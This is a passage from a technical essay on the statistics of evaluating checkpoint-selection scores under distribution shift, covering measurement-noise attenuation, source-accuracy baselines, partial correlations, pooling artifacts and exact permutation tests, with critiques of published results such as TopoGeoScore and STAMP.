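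At the second severity of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the checkpoint TopoGeoScore selected was 0.004 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. That is a difference of one correct answer in 25,000, which is too small to be evidence that the oracle is the better checkpoint. A measured gap of zero doesn't prove that the selector found the best checkpoint either, since the selected one may have scored highest among several good ones by chance.

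All this assumes that the evaluator wants to know how accurate the models will be on new images. If the evaluator instead wants the best model for one fixed collection, and has labelled all of it, the measured accuracies are exact for that purpose.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Errors in the target accuracies also lower the correlation that a selector can reach, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Suppose each measured accuracy equals the true accuracy plus an error that is unrelated to both the true accuracy and the selector's score. The errors do not change the covariance between scores and accuracies on average, but they increase the variance of the measured accuracies, which is part of the denominator of Pearson's r. The result is

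r with measured accuracy = r with true accuracy × √( V / (V + E) )

where V is the variance of the true accuracies across candidates and E is the variance of the errors.

Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A perfect selector, whose scores increase linearly with true accuracy, then has a correlation of only √(1 / 1.49), or about 0.82, with the measured accuracies. If the true accuracies and the errors are normally distributed and there are many candidates, its Spearman's ρ is about 0.81 and its Kendall's τ about 0.61. Measurement error alone thus makes the selector appear to misorder almost a fifth of all pairs.

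As with the oracle, an error common to all candidates does not affect the correlation, because it shifts every accuracy equally. If the candidates share test images and the errors specific to each have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, the ceiling on the correlation rises to 0.94. The spread of the candidates' true accuracies matters just as much. With a spread of 10 points and errors of 0.7 points, the ceiling is 0.998, so attenuation hardly affects evaluations that include many weak checkpoints. Attenuation is strongest among near-ties, where restriction of range already lowers the correlation.

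The standard correction divides the measured correlation by the ceiling. In the example, a measured r of 0.70 becomes 0.70 / 0.82 = 0.85. The ceiling depends on V, which the evaluator can estimate by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured accuracies. Alternatively, the evaluator can correlate the candidates' accuracies on two random halves of the test set. If this correlation is h, the share V / (V + E) for the full test set is 2h / (1 + h). The example would give an h of about 0.51 and a share of 0.67, and the square root of that share is again the ceiling of 0.82.

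The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the scores and the true accuracies, and that the estimate of the errors' variance is right. The first assumption can fail when a selector computes its scores on the same target images that the evaluator uses to measure accuracy. The formula is exact for Pearson's r but only approximate for rank correlations. With few candidates, the estimate of V is unreliable, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1. Evaluators should correct only for errors in the accuracies. Random variation in the scores is a weakness of the selector, because an engineer will have to choose with those scores.

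### Giving less weight to uncertain pairs

Another remedy, for measures based on pairs, is to give less weight to pairs whose order is uncertain. Nakai and colleagues do this for their sign-error rate, using a weight from *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020). The weight applies to the drop in accuracy, but the same reasoning works for target accuracy.

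Let δ be the measured difference between two models. If each model's measured value is within δ/2 of its true value, the measured order must be correct. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the accuracy, limits the probability of a larger error to at most 2·exp(−2m(δ/2)²) for each model. The weight combines the bounds for the two models:

w = max( 0, (1 − 2·exp(−2m(δ/2)²))² − 0.5 )

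The squared term is a lower bound on the probability that the order is correct, calculated as if the two errors were independent. A pair counts only if this bound exceeds one half, and w approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the difference grows.

| Measured difference | Weight with 2,000 images | Weight with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 points | 0 | 0.46 |
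| 5 points | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 points | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With these values, the bracket in the formula is negative for very small differences, and squaring it makes it positive. As a result, an exact tie gets the maximum weight of 0.5 in the formula as both papers print it. Implementations should set the bracket to zero when it is negative.

The weighted sign-error rate is the average of the pairs' errors, with each pair weighted by w. This average is unreliable if only a few pairs keep any weight, so both studies also calculate an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If ten of 100 pairs have equal weight and the others have none, the effective size is 10. Dziugaite and colleagues trained ten networks per setting, which gives 100 pairs for each comparison of two settings, and discarded comparisons with an effective size below 12. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only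 328 remained, because width hardly changed the networks' performance. For many of the measures, the filter lowered the average sign-error rate, as one would expect if noise had been reversing some pairs at random. The worst-case rates did not seem to change.

The weight is very conservative. With 2,000 images, it excludes differences below 4.4 points, whereas the paired standard error in the earlier example was 0.5 points. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the smaller variance at accuracies near 90%, and the weight ignores that both models were tested on the same images. Evaluators with per-image results could instead keep pairs that differ by more than two paired standard errors, about 1 point in that example.

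Any such filter removes near-ties, so a good weighted result applies only to models whose accuracies differ by enough to measure. Testing a selector on near-ties requires more labelled images. If two models disagree on 5% of images, reducing the standard error of their accuracy difference to 0.25 percentage points takes about 8,000 labelled images.

### Test images and training seeds

A second source of variation is the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. Their measured accuracies differ partly because the networks' true accuracies differ and partly because the test set is finite.

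*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates real differences between training runs from test-set noise. For standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the true accuracy of different runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Some seeds did noticeably better on the test set, but mostly by luck with individual images, and all seeds would do almost equally well on new images from the same distribution. A selector can therefore gain almost nothing by choosing among such runs. If the runs disagree on 5% of 10,000 test images, even scores equal to their true accuracies would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with their measured accuracies.

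This result does not hold in every setting. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large, test accuracy could vary by more than 15% between runs, and the true accuracies varied considerably too. The paper also found real differences between runs under distribution shift.

Test-set noise makes it uncertain whether one particular checkpoint is better than another on the target, and more labelled images reduce this noise. Real differences between seeds are part of what a selector should detect, so they don't count as noise in this comparison. Seed variation adds uncertainty to general claims about a training method or a selector, such as that one learning rate gives better models than another or that a selector works on new training runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between asking whether two measured scores differ and asking whether the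 underlying methods differ over repeated runs.

More test images cannot replace more training runs. Suppose an evaluator compares two learning rates with one run each, the standard deviation of true target accuracy between seeds is 1 point, and the test set adds a paired error of 0.5 points. The standard error of the comparison is √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 points. Ten times as many test images reduce it only to 1.4 points, while five runs per learning rate reduce the part due to seeds from 1.4 to 0.6 points. Similarly, unlimited test images would show which of Hazratian and colleagues' 21 checkpoints is best on CIFAR-10.1, but all 21 come from a single training run.

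## Baselines, training progress and pooled data

More test images and training runs make a correlation more precise, but a precise correlation may still reveal little about a selector. Source accuracy may predict target accuracy just as well as the selector's score does. The score and target accuracy may both rise during training for unrelated reasons. The evaluator may also have pooled results from models that a selector would never have to choose between.

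### Source accuracy as a baseline

Engineers nearly always know the source accuracies of their candidates, so a new score is useful only if it improves on them. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that the target accuracies of many models follow their source accuracies closely, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The pattern holds if there is a number a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model,

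| Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) | ≤ ε

If a is positive, models that do better on the source also do better on the target. The transformation preserves order, so it doesn't affect Spearman's ρ. If all candidates lay exactly on a rising line, source accuracy would have a ρ of 1 with target accuracy, and choosing the model with the highest source accuracy would give the oracle. The same would be true of any score that ranked the candidates in the same order as source accuracy.

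The relation between source and target accuracy can hold for a target dataset as a whole but fail for a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets of target images on which models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to search for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation between source and target accuracy.

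On chest X-rays from a hospital system left out of training, Pearson's correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall, but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about a sixth of the total. If the target data resembled either subset, choosing the model with the highest source accuracy would tend to give a worse model. On PACS, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 contained only 6% of the images.

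A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models that the search had not used. Most of the correlations stayed negative, and on the chest X-rays this held even when the new models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Finding the subsets required target labels, and the results do not show how often targets in practice consist mostly of images like those in the subsets.

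Source accuracy is therefore a strong baseline on many benchmarks, but it fails on some subsets. A selector that mostly follows source accuracy will do well on the same benchmarks and fail on the same subsets.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely a score and target accuracy still agree after source accuracy has been accounted for. Let ρ_sa be the correlation between score and target accuracy, ρ_sb the correlation between score and source accuracy, and ρ_ab the correlation between target and source accuracy. Then

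ρ_sa·b = (ρ_sa − ρ_sb ρ_ab) / √( (1 − ρ_sb²)(1 − ρ_ab²) )

If source accuracy were the only connection between score and target accuracy, their expected correlation would be the product ρ_sb ρ_ab. The partial correlation is zero if the actual correlation equals this product, and negative if the actual correlation is smaller.

In the running example, suppose source accuracy ranks the checkpoints A B D C E F, from worst to best. This is the true order except that C and D have changed places, so ρ_ab = 0.943. Selector P has a correlation of 0.829 with source accuracy and 0.657 with target accuracy, which gives

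(0.657 − 0.829 × 0.943) / √( (1 − 0.829²)(1 − 0.943²) ) = −0.67

P's positive correlation with target accuracy comes entirely from its agreement with source accuracy. Where the two rank models differently, P is usually wrong. Selecting by source accuracy gives F, the oracle, so an engineer who selected by P instead would lose 7 points.

### STAMP and the source baseline

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, report both the source baseline and partial correlations for their selector. STAMP uses pairs of source images. For chest X-rays, it compares 2,000 pairs of images taken of the same patient at different visits with 2,000 pairs from different patients. SV is the average squared distance between a model's outputs for two images of the same patient, and AV is the same average for different patients. The score is

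STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

A ResNet-18 had an SV of 0.0050 and an AV of 0.0224, which gave it a score of 0.78. The score is based on the idea that a robust model should respond more to a patient's condition than to posture or scanner settings, and so give similar outputs for the same patient.

The main experiment covers 44 models and four external collections of chest X-rays. Performance is measured by AUROC, averaged over diseases. For each disease, AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. The table shows each method's ρ with target AUROC on one collection, VinDr-CXR, and its average ρ over all four.

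| Method | Data used | ρ on VinDr-CXR | Average ρ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source AUROC | labelled source | 0.861 | 0.727 | 44 |
| STAMP | source image pairs | 0.855 | 0.715 | 44 |
| STAMP with rotated copies as pairs | source images | 0.860 | 0.709 | 31 |
| STAMP with synthetic pairs | source images | 0.856 | 0.670 | 31 |
| ATC | unlabelled target | 0.448 | 0.380 | 44 |

STAMP has the highest average of the methods that use neither target data nor source labels, but the ordinary source AUROC is slightly better on average and on three of the four collections. This version of STAMP needs only a record of which images belong to the same patient, which is an advantage when the source has no reliable disease labels. With a labelled source test set, an engineer could rank the models about as well by source AUROC.

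The last column matters because the methods were not all scored on the same models. Several other baselines used 40 models. STAMP's own ρ on VinDr-CXR depends on the choice of models. It was 0.855 for all 44 models but 0.89 for a group of 40. For the 31 models fine-tuned with disease labels it was 0.820, apparently also on VinDr-CXR. If the variant with rotated copies used these 31 models, its 0.860 should be compared with 0.820 rather than 0.855, and the variant would be ahead. For a fair comparison, every method should be scored on the models they all share.

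On the fourth collection, RSNA, which covers only pneumonia, ρ was 0.311 for STAMP and 0.291 for source AUROC. Computing STAMP from the pneumonia output alone raised its ρ to 0.663. Source AUROC should also be computed for pneumonia alone, because an average over 14 diseases is a poor guide to a model's performance on one. Otherwise, the comparison would credit STAMP with an improvement that may come from knowing the target disease.

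### What the partial correlations add

Two scores can have nearly the same correlation with target accuracy and still contain different information. On VinDr-CXR, STAMP's partial correlation given source AUROC is 0.545. Mahbub and Biswas do not report the correlation between the two scores, but a value of 0.80 would account for this result:

(0.855 − 0.80 × 0.861) / √( (1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.861²) ) = 0.545

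If the two scores had correlated at 0.95, the partial correlation would have been only 0.23, even with each score alone predicting performance just as well as before. Also controlling for the number of parameters lowered the reported partial correlation only slightly, to 0.536, so STAMP does more than identify the larger models.

STAMP's partial correlation of 0.545 applies only to the variation that source AUROC leaves unexplained. Source AUROC explains 74% (0.861²) of the variation in target performance ranks. STAMP explains 30% (0.545²) of the remaining 26%, or 8% of the total. The best weighted combination of the two would raise the correlation from 0.861 to about 0.90, but choosing those weights requires target labels, so the gain in practice would likely be smaller. STAMP looks more promising as an addition to source AUROC than as a replacement.

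The evidence is stronger for 27 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Here each similar pair is two images of the same class, and the method first puts the models' confidences on a comparable scale.

| Target | ρ of STAMP | Partial ρ given ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street (households in different regions and income groups) | 0.940 | 0.804 |
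| ImageNet-A (deliberately difficult photographs) | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C (synthetic corruptions) | 0.905 | 0.662 |

The paper's text gives the ObjectNet partial correlation as 0.935 instead of 0.949. Mahbub and Biswas left out models with broken output layers and ImageNet accuracy of at most 0.2%, so they did not inflate the correlations.

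Across 27 models on Dollar Street, ImageNet accuracy alone had a ρ of 0.902, compared with 0.940 for STAMP. ImageNet accuracy leaves 19% of the variation in ranks unexplained, and STAMP accounts for about two thirds of that, which is why its partial correlation is as high as 0.804 even though the two values of ρ differ by only 0.038. These correlations do not show whether STAMP's top-scoring model was more accurate than the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy.

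### What partial correlation cannot remove

A positive partial correlation may also arise because source accuracy is an imperfect measure of a model's general quality. Suppose a score, source accuracy and target accuracy all reflect the same underlying quality with unrelated errors, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. Controlling for the quality itself would reduce the correlation between the score and target accuracy to zero, but controlling for source accuracy reduces it only to (0.8 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.44.

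The score would still help an engineer in this situation, because averaging two imperfect measurements is better than using one. But a larger or more carefully labelled source test set might help just as much. This possibility is relevant to the chest X-rays, where Mahbub and Biswas estimate that label noise affects 10–15% of same-patient pairs. Noise may not explain their partial correlation, but it could, so the correlation is not proof of a separate kind of robustness.

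The formula also adjusts for source accuracy only linearly, in ranks or in raw values. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fitted a more flexible curve. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested checkpoints on the source task and seven shifted test sets. For each shifted test set, the curve predicts a checkpoint's accuracy from its source accuracy. If the curve predicts 60% and the checkpoint reaches 63%, the residual is 3 points. They then correlated the residuals from one test set with those from another.

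If the curves are replaced with straight lines, this procedure gives exactly the partial correlation in the formula above. Evaluating a selector the same way would mean fitting a second curve that predicts its score from source accuracy, then correlating the residuals of the score with those of target accuracy. Comparing checkpoints of one model at a time also prevents model size from influencing the result.

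Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. For some models, checkpoints that did better than expected on one shifted test set also did better than expected on another, while for other models they did worse than expected on the second set. The correlations didn't clearly strengthen with model size. The study examined agreement between test sets rather than selectors, but it is relevant to how far a selector's partial correlation can be trusted. If different checkpoints exceed expectations on different targets, a score that identifies them on one target may fail on another.

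### Quantities that change during training

When the candidates are checkpoints from one training run, accuracy usually rises over time, and so do many model properties unrelated to robustness. If target accuracy rises at every checkpoint, any measure that also rises at every checkpoint has a ρ of 1 with it, even the time each file was saved. The training step is therefore a second baseline, alongside source accuracy, and the corresponding selection rule is to take the last checkpoint.

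Hazratian and colleagues examined this problem on OGBN-Arxiv, a network of research papers linked by citations, where models classify papers by subject and the target consists of papers from later years. They trained two graph neural networks with different seeds and saved 21 checkpoints of each. They correlated many geometric measures with target accuracy, before and after accounting for the training epoch (the number of passes through the training data) and accuracy on source validation data. The table shows one measure from each of four families.

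| Measure | ρ | Partial ρ, epoch | Partial ρ, validation accuracy | Partial ρ, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat trace (how heat would spread over the graph) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Hodge measure (complexity of the links and triangles) | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Persistence of separate pieces | 0.96 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Persistence of loops | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

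The last two measures describe how long separate pieces and loops survive as one connects points at growing distances. Their ordinary correlations are almost the same and would count as excellent in most papers. After accounting for epoch and validation accuracy, one is weakly negative and the other moderately positive. The ρ of 0.96 was due to training progress, so an engineer choosing between equally trained models with similar validation accuracy would have no reason to prefer a high value of that measure. For the heat trace, the same adjustment revealed a moderate association with accuracy that training progress had hidden.

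To account for two quantities, one applies the partial correlation formula twice. With e for the epoch,

ρ_sa·be = (ρ_sa·b − ρ_se·b ρ_ae·b) / √( (1 − ρ_se·b²)(1 − ρ_ae·b²) )

The first application removes validation accuracy from all three correlations, and the second removes the epoch from what is left.

The partial correlation becomes unstable when the score, target accuracy and epoch all rise together. For example, if target accuracy has a correlation of 0.96 with the score and 0.98 with the epoch, a correlation of 0.97 between score and epoch gives a partial correlation of 0.19, while 0.985 gives −0.15. A few checkpoints could cause that change of 0.015, which reverses the sign. The −0.29 in the table is therefore better evidence that little of the original correlation remained than that the measure works in reverse.

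The table also makes the measures look better than they are, because it shows only the one from each family that did best after both adjustments. A measure chosen in advance would probably have a weaker partial correlation. Hazratian and colleagues conclude that the persistence family has the most stable signal, but they advise against treating its members as separate discoveries. For one of the two runs, they also plot measures with correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98. They describe these correlations as a consistency check rather than evidence that the measures can select between models or seeds.

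The same caution applies to the main TopoGeoScore experiment on CIFAR-10, where the score had a ρ of 0.945 over 21 checkpoints from one run. The results include no comparison with the epoch number or source accuracy, so they do not show how much the score adds to either. If target accuracy rose through most of the run, the epoch number alone would also have had a high ρ. Reporting the correlation for the epoch number and the accuracy of the last checkpoint would help settle this without new experiments.

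Evaluators can also remove the effect of training progress by choosing which candidates to compare. If they compare finished runs, as Nakai and colleagues do, or checkpoints from different runs at the same epoch, the candidates don't differ in training time. Within a run, they can limit the comparison to checkpoints with nearly the same source accuracy. Liu and colleagues' results for such checkpoints show that little correlation may then remain.

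### Mixing architectures

Pooling models of different kinds can raise or lower a correlation. The table uses the two architectures from the weight-decay example, one with model accuracies of 50%, 52% and 54% and the other with 64%, 66% and 68%. The first selector, also from that example, ranks the better architecture higher but reverses the order of the models within each architecture. The other two selectors rank the models perfectly within each architecture.

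| Scores, first architecture | Scores, second architecture | ρ within each | ρ over all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −0.54 |

The second selector's correlation drops somewhat because its scores for the two architectures overlap, although the architectures' accuracies don't. The third selector's correlation is reversed because it gives higher scores to the less accurate architecture, perhaps because that architecture produces larger raw outputs.

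The relevant correlation depends on which models an engineer is choosing between. An engineer tuning one architecture needs the correlation within that architecture, and the third selector would work well. If the engineer is choosing from a collection of downloaded models, the correlation over the whole collection is the relevant one, and the third selector would pick a model with 54% accuracy when one with 68% was available.

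The correlations above 0.95 that Yu and colleagues noted in single-architecture papers therefore still hold for the easier task of ranking models within one architecture, but they do not show that a score can compare architectures. A score may still work within one architecture despite the much lower correlations in Yu and colleagues' own mixed pools.

Besides architecture, the way models are trained affects how well a score ranks them. On PACS, the average ρ of MaNo was 0.489 for models from ordinary training and 0.788 for models trained with RSC, a method designed to improve performance under shift. The average ρ of COTT, which compares the distributions of predicted and true labels, rose from 0.636 to 0.831 when the models were trained on blends of images. Yu and colleagues also found that pretraining had a large influence. Three of the four best scores ranked models better if their pretraining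 had not used class labels directly, while the fourth did best with ordinary supervised pretraining.

A difference between groups of models can affect a correlation, as in STAMP's chest X-ray results. The 31 models fine-tuned with disease labels scored between 0.754 and 0.805, while the eight with only a final layer trained on top of a frozen general-purpose network scored between 0.626 and 0.754. The fine-tuned group also did better on the target, so the separation between the groups contributes to the overall ρ of 0.855. But Mahbub and Biswas also report a ρ of 0.820 within the fine-tuned group, which shows that this separation cannot be the main reason for STAMP's success.

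Pooling target images can also affect the measured correlation. On PACS, ATC had a ρ of 0.708 across all seven object categories pooled, but between 0.737 and 0.878 within each category, so the pooled result here understates how well the score works for any one category.

### One set of 105 rows

Pooling different models may match a choice that engineers face, but pooling different targets doesn't, because engineers can't choose the target. Hazratian and colleagues nevertheless pool the five severities of corrupted CIFAR-10 images in one of their two main results. They treat each pair of checkpoint and severity as a row, which gives 105 rows for the 21 checkpoints.

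All their selectors use only source data, so the 105 rows contain only 21 different scores (assuming no ties between checkpoints), each repeated five times. Every checkpoint's accuracy falls as the corruption increases, but no source-only score can reflect this.

Suppose the severities differ so much that the worst checkpoint at one severity is more accurate than the best at the next. A score that ranks the 21 checkpoints perfectly at every severity then has a ρ of 0.20 over the 105 rows. A score that detects the severity but gives all 21 checkpoints the same value at each severity has a ρ of 0.98, although it is useless for choosing a checkpoint. Selectors that use unlabelled target images could benefit from this effect, so a pooled comparison would be unfair to source-only selectors.

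More generally, suppose a checkpoint's accuracy is the sum of a checkpoint effect with variance V_c and a severity effect with variance V_s. If a source-only score has a Pearson correlation of r at each severity, then

pooled r = r × √( V_c / (V_c + V_s) )

The second factor depends on the checkpoints and the corruptions, not on the selector. If both effects have the same variance, the factor is 0.71, so the pooled correlation cannot exceed 0.71 even for a perfect score.

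The published results show a reduction of about this size. The table gives correlations with the signs reversed where necessary, so TopoGeoScore's published −0.641 appears as 0.641. The means are averages over the five severities.

| Selector | ρ at single severities | Mean ρ | Pooled ρ | Mean gap | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torsion-only | 0.904 to 0.934 | 0.915 | 0.629 | 0.15 points | 0 |
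| Ricci-only | 0.516 to 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.265 | 18.5 points | 14.1 points |
| Fixed GeoScore | 0.505 to 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.415 | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Topology-aware fixed | 0.834 to 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.622 | 0.15 points | 0 |
| TopoGeoScore | 0.862 to 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.641 | 0.15 points | 0 |

The pooled correlation makes TopoGeoScore look much weaker than it was at any severity. Ricci-only also had a higher ρ than fixed GeoScore at four of the five severities but has a much lower pooled ρ, probably because pooled ranks partly reflect the size of accuracy differences. Ricci-only's preferred checkpoint was at least 14 points behind the oracle at every severity, so in the pooled ranking it falls below many rows from more severe corruptions. At a single severity, it can fall below at most 20 other checkpoints.

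The pooled gap is also flawed, because it repeats the severity-1 gap and leaves out the other four severities. The most accurate of the 105 rows, which serves as the pooled oracle, is always a checkpoint on the mildest corruption, severity 1. A source-only selector gives its preferred checkpoint the same score in five rows, so something unrelated to the selector must determine which row counts as its choice. For all five selectors in the table, the published accuracy is the one from severity 1.

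This ambiguity may explain another result in the same paper. Hazratian and colleagues retrained TopoGeoScore several times, each time leaving out one part of the procedure. When they left out the invariance loss, which keeps the score stable under small changes to the representation, the pooled ρ barely changed, from 0.641 to 0.645. But the accuracy of the selected row fell from 92.536% to 70.546%, and the gap grew from zero to 22 points. They conclude that the invariance loss is critical for selection and that a rank correlation alone can be misleading.

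But the full TopoGeoScore selects a checkpoint whose accuracy is 92.536% at severity 1 and exactly 70.546% at severity 5. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/50,000, so another checkpoint is unlikely to have matched the second value by chance. The version without the invariance loss therefore probably picked the same checkpoint, and the evaluation read its accuracy from a different row. Rounding differences between five scores that should be equal could have caused this.

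This is an inference from the published tables, and confirming it would require the scores for individual rows. If it is correct, the 22 points measure the difference between mild and severe corruption, and the experiment provides no evidence that the invariance loss improves the choice of checkpoint. At severity 5, this checkpoint was only 0.42 points behind the oracle.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by computing ρ and the gap separately for each target and then averaging them. Yu and colleagues do this for the correlations in their domain generalization datasets, computing one for each combination of source and target. For the corrupted images, evaluators can also average each checkpoint's accuracy over the five severities first, which leaves 21 rows and a single oracle. The checkpoint TopoGeoScore selects averages 83.09% over the severities. The five separate oracles average 83.24%,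 which no single checkpoint can exceed, so the gap on this measure is at most 0.15 points.

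## Testing one correlation on a small set of models

Even with a single target and a suitable candidate set, chance alone can produce a high correlation if the set is small. The usual safeguard is a significance test, which starts from the null hypothesis that a selector's scores are unrelated to the models' target accuracies. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is at most 5%.

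### Counting the orderings

If the scores carry no information, the selector is equally likely to put n models in any of n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. For a small set, one can run an exact permutation test by listing all these orders and computing ρ for each. The exact one-sided p-value is the share of orders with a ρ at least as high as the observed one. The two-sided p-value is twice as large because it also counts orders with a ρ at least as far below zero.

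Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. One matches the order of their accuracies and one reverses it, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. No result with four models can therefore be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. *Triangle T(n,v) read by rows*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists how many of these orders give each sum of squared rank differences. The p-values for Spearman's rank correlation can be calculated from these counts.

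| ρ with five models | Orders with this ρ | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.117 | 0.233 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.175 | 0.350 |

Only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is significant at the two-sided 5% level. Each of the four orders with ρ = 0.9 differs from perfect agreement by one swap of adjacent models, so a single such swap is enough to lose significance.

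Selector P has a ρ of 0.657 on the six checkpoints of the running example. Of the 720 possible orders of six checkpoints, 63 have a ρ at least that high, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.088. The two-sided p-value is 0.175. Selector Q has a ρ of −0.143 and a two-sided p-value of 0.80. Six models are too few to show that either selector's ranking differs from a random one.

A one-sided test is reasonable if the evaluator fixed the score's direction in advance, because a selector that ranks models backwards is useless to an engineer. An evaluator who would have reversed the score after seeing a strong negative correlation needs the two-sided p-value, because a strong correlation in either direction would have counted as success.

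### Five models on ImageNet-C

Hazratian and colleagues tested their geometric measures on five public variants of one image classifier, ConvNeXt-T. The source was ImageNet and the target was ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of it. For torsion and three other measures, they report a rank correlation of ρ = 0.90 with a p-value of 0.037, which would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The exact two-sided p-value is 0.083, since five of the 120 orders do at least this well and five are reversed at least as strongly. The published figure matches a common approximation, which converts the correlation into

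t = ρ √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Here t = 0.9 × √(3 / 0.19) = 3.58, which gives p = 0.037. The approximation treats ρ as continuous, but with five models and no ties it can take only 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For perfect agreement, the formula divides by zero and software reports a p-value of zero, although two orders in 120 would do as well.

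Statistical software does not always prevent this error. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a guide to the widely used Python library SciPy, explains that the t distribution is accurate only for large samples and recommends a permutation test for small ones. But SciPy's ordinary Spearman function still returns the approximate p-value. R can compute exact p-values for fewer than ten observations, according to the documentation quoted in *simulate spearman*. A correlation across the same five models can therefore appear significant in one program and not in the other.

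A one-sided test would give p = 5/120 = 0.042, but the paper reports a positive correlation on ImageNet-C, whereas low torsion went with high accuracy among the CIFAR-10 checkpoints. Unless the paper left out a minus sign, a selector that prefers low torsion would have ranked the five ImageNet models almost exactly backwards, and a one-sided test in the direction set by the CIFAR-10 results would give p = 0.99.

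### Critical values

A critical value is the smallest ρ that reaches a given significance level. The exact values in the table come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. York's columns are one-sided, so the two-sided 5% values are in its 0.025 column. The last column here gives the two-sided 5% threshold from the t approximation.

| Models | One-sided 5% | Two-sided 5% | Two-sided 1% | Two-sided 5%, t approximation |
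|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 1.000 | none | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.648 | 0.794 | 0.632 |
| 21 | 0.370 | 0.436 | 0.556 | 0.433 |
| 27 | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| 44 | 0.251 | 0.298 | 0.386 | 0.297 |

The approximation is too lenient for five or six models but nearly correct for 21. A researcher with 21 independent models will reach the same conclusion at the 5% level whether or not they use it.

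Hazratian and colleagues plot many measures for 21 checkpoints and shade the region with |ρ| below 0.37 as not significant. This is the one-sided 5% threshold, but the shading covers both positive and negative correlations, so a measure unrelated to accuracy would fall outside it about 10% of the time. The two-sided threshold is 0.436, so measures with |ρ| between 0.37 and 0.436 look significant in the plots but are not. The paper's tables report two-sided p-values, which is inconsistent with the plots.

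Readers can use the formula for t to check published p-values. In the pooled results with 105 rows, Ricci-only has ρ = 0.265 and a published p-value of 0.00006. The formula gives 0.006, so the published value probably has the wrong exponent.

Larger candidate sets have too many orders to list (21 models have about 5 × 10¹⁹), so evaluators compute ρ for a random sample of them. With 10,000 random orders, the smallest p-value one can justify is about 1 in 10,000, even if none of them gives a correlation as strong as the observed one. Mahbub and Biswas say they used 10,000 permutations, which is consistent with their p-values of at most 0.0001 for the ImageNet models. But they also describe values below 10⁻¹⁰ for the chest X-ray models as permutation p-values, and those must come from a formula such as the t approximation. The correlations are still clearly significant, but p-values that small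 are only as reliable as the approximation is far out in the tail.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is usually more informative than a p-value, which compares the observed correlation with zero. The interval shows the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the data. The true correlation here is the correlation across a very large population of models from which the candidates were randomly sampled.

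The sampling distribution of ρ is skewed when the true value is near 1, because ρ cannot exceed 1. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near its ends and makes the distribution more symmetric:

z = ½ ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose the standard error

SE = √( (1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3) )

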